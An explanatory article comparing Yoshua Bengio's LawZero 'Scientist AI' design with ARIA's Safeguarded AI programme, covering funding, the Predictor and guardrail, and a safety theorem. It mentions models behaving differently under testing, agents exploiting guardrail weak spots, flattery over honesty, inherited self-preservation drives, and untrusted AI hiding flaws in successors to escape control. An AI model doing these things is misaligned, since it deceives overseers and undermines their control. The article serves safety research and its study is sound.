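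LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Bengio expected this to pay for about 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). A Gates Foundation grant took the total past US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). That is more than twice Safeguarded AI's whole budget. The money is for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to Soltys' *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

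LawZero looks a lot like the organisation that ARIA wanted to create with the TA2 grant, but there is no public evidence that it applied. LawZero is based in Montreal, while ARIA wanted a UK non-profit. An application would also have created a conflict of interest, because Bengio was advising the team that ran the competition. The only documented connection is a 2026 paper in which Bengio and 15 co-authors thank ARIA and nine other organisations for their support. They don't say what ARIA paid for or who received the money, and several of them work outside LawZero.

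### How the 2026 design works

An ordinary language model first learns to continue a text as a person would, then learns to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks the first stage can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and the second can teach a model to please people instead of telling them the truth. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both the data and the training objective.

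They would label nearly all text as something somebody said, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would count as verified facts. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would enter the data as a record that a certain society made this claim in 2025, and that record would be true even though the claim is false. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that engineers could label whole databases at a time instead of judging each sentence.

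The central component is the Predictor. Given a statement y and a context x, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true in that context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior P(y | x, D), where D is the labelled dataset.

Another component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that could explain the data. If the data includes somebody's claim, the Explainer must list the claim being true as one of these possible facts, and the Predictor must give it a probability. In an invented example, an engineer who works for a dam's owner says the dam is sound, and the Predictor might give this a 70% probability. If a sound dam has a 99.9% chance of surviving the winter and an unsound one has a 90% chance, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 97%. A model that treated the engineer's claim as true would give 99.9%.

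The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data. Developers may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people see its answers. This rule addresses an old worry that an AI system built only to answer questions might learn to make the world easier to predict if developers reward it for accurate forecasts. Bengio's extreme example is a world where everyone is dead. The Predictor can still estimate the consequences of giving an answer, but its training gives it no incentive to favor one consequence over another.

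Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a given harm with and without the answer. It withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), reaches a threshold. A rise from one in a million to two in a million therefore counts about as much as a rise from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Compared with Bengio's 2024 guardrail, which limited the probability itself, the new rule is stricter about doubling a tiny risk but more lenient about adding a little to a large one.

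### The case for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to infer facts instead of imitating speakers, because facts explain more. A single fact about a chemical can account for what hundreds of people wrote about it, whereas a model without that fact must explain each remark separately. They also argue that with enough computing power, the Predictor's probabilities will approach the posterior and rarely exceed it by much. For example, it should almost never give a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%.

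This result follows almost immediately from the assumption that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions people will ask. They also assume that a correct theory of the world is among those considered, that the data reveal enough about it, and that the Predictor interprets sentences as people mean them. They defend these assumptions informally and suggest tests, such as checking whether a question gets the same answer after translation. The paper reports no experiments and describes the labelling system only as a set of requirements.

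Even if the assumptions hold, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. This matters for a guardrail because an attacker will look for those questions. The paper leaves such attacks to future work.

### The case for safety

The safety argument is about what could go wrong before the Predictor reaches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than an acceptable amount. They group all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior, and prove that

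probability of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network is still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. As a hypothetical example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm.

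The paper gives that figure only as an illustration, and the errors would probably not be independent. One false belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause thousands of errors. The theorem does not require independence, but without it there is much less reason to think that R is so small. Nobody can calculate R or C directly, and the paper acknowledges that experiments could show R to be too large but could not by themselves prove it small enough.

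The theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimates, so it does not protect against a danger that the data do not reveal. Similarly, a proof certificate does not protect against a danger that the world model omits. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

Another difficulty is that some predictions make themselves true. If voters trust an AI's election forecast, whichever candidate it names might win because of the forecast. Bengio and colleagues would let the surrounding software choose among the self-fulfilling answers, using rules that people can audit. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that any such choice gives the system a possible way to steer events. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range of probabilities calculated by a fixed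 rule, though a wide range may not help someone who has to make a decision.

### First a guardrail, then an agent

In the April 2026 interview, Bengio described two uses for the Predictor. It could act as a guardrail on existing agents, blocking any action too likely to cause harm. It could also be the basis of a new agent, which would use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal. Bengio had previously put most emphasis on AI without goals, and he told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he could have explained the plan better.

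One objection is that a capable agent may learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. Bengio agrees that every neural network makes mistakes, and he called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless". He replies that the Predictor can estimate how reliable its own answers are, so the guardrail can reject an action when that reliability is low. He also says developers can train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and keep the agent from exploiting areas where the guardrail is unreliable.

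LawZero can train the guardrail and the agent together only for the agent it hopes to build later. If the guardrail is attached to another company's agent, its main defence is to recognise its own weak spots, which may be hardest when an agent is searching for them. This use, which Bengio expects to come first, is therefore the more vulnerable of the two. He said in the interview that similar mathematics would give LawZero's own agent a guarantee too, but the 2026 paper covers only the Predictor and leaves agents to future work.

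### Comparing the two agendas

Neither ARIA nor Bengio trusts testing alone. In 2024 Bengio worried that models might recognise tests and behave differently, and this has since happened. Both want explicit estimates of uncertainty and limits on the probability of harm. Both want one system to act and another to check it, although Bengio's future agent would use the same network for both jobs.

Their methods differ more:

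| | Safeguarded AI, 2024 plan | Safeguarded AI since May 2026 | Scientist AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Description of the world** | Formal models that people can audit | Formal models, mainly of software and hardware | Statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code |
| **Definition of harm** | Formal safety specification | Formal safety specification | Ordinary language, with several possible readings |
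| **Evidence of safety** | Proof certificates, with some probability estimates allowed | Mainly proof certificates | Probability estimates, plus a theorem about training |
| **AI models** | Leading models that a TA2 team would adapt and contain | Other developers' models | A new model with its own training objective |
| **Scope** | Bounded fields such as power grids | Mainly cybersecurity | Any question that people can put into words |

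The choice between formal and ordinary language dates from 2024, and Bengio has since spoken about it more bluntly. He told 80,000 Hours that many researchers working on safe-by-design AI need a mathematical formula for harm, and that writing one is "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved. He did not mention ARIA, but Dalrymple's original method needed such a formula.

Bengio's criticism is convincing for an AI that deals with people, but it has less force against ARIA's current projects because software is much easier to specify. No proof checker can verify that the Predictor interprets the word "harm" correctly. The Explainer makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the Predictor itself assigns the probabilities to each step.

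Safeguarded AI moved further from Scientist AI when ARIA dropped its plans for amortised inference and specially adapted models. According to ARIA, the programme is now backing eight projects with £22 million to see whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Some of this work concerns containing AI agents, so the programme still addresses risks from AI itself, but it does so by securing the software around an agent.

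The political aims have also diverged. Bengio, unlike Ammann, still makes international agreement a central aim. He hopes for a treaty and suggested in April that a coalition of countries could fund safe AI and use it to gain a say in how the technology develops. The commitment from Canada and Germany is a small step in that direction.

### Time, cost and competition

Scientist AI may arrive too late to affect the systems it is meant to replace. Bengio thinks the full agent could take years rather than months, so he proposes releasing a rough guardrail early, even if it does not meet all the theory's conditions, and using the time gained to build something stronger. He also argues that the stakes justify trying even without any assurance of success, which is a good reason to fund the research but does not make it more likely to finish in time.

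Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same network and most of the same raw data. A guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing cost, though Bengio thinks a smaller, specialised one could be enough. The full agent would need as much computing power as the leading models. He put the cost of training a full-scale model from scratch in the billions, so even the money from Canada and Germany would pay only for a demonstration.

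LawZero plans two kinds of experiment to persuade others to fund the rest of the work. In one, it would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would retrain an existing larger model with the new objective, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Bengio hopes to show that the models become more honest without losing ability. This may be hard to measure, because his team found that most freely available models score lower on benchmarks after a little extra training on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them to the benchmarks.

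Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because a system that understands causes should handle new situations better. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were true. Bengio replied that companies are absorbed in short-term competition, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, but companies will probably want to see a working model.

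### Dalrymple and Bengio on the danger

In 2026 Dalrymple put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 5%. Bengio gave a figure of 20% in 2023, but declined to give one in the April 2026 interview because he saw no scientific way to calculate it. He said even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable.

Bengio has become more hopeful about the technical problem. He now sees a way to avoid losing control of AI by accident, and thinks it more likely that a small group will use AI to seize power. But his hope depends on developers adopting Scientist AI or something equally safe, and he does not expect their current methods to be enough.

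Bengio warned most urgently against letting untrusted AI systems design their successors, because they could hide flaws that help later versions escape human control. Safeguarded AI's proofs cannot yet prevent this, because nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a general-purpose AI.
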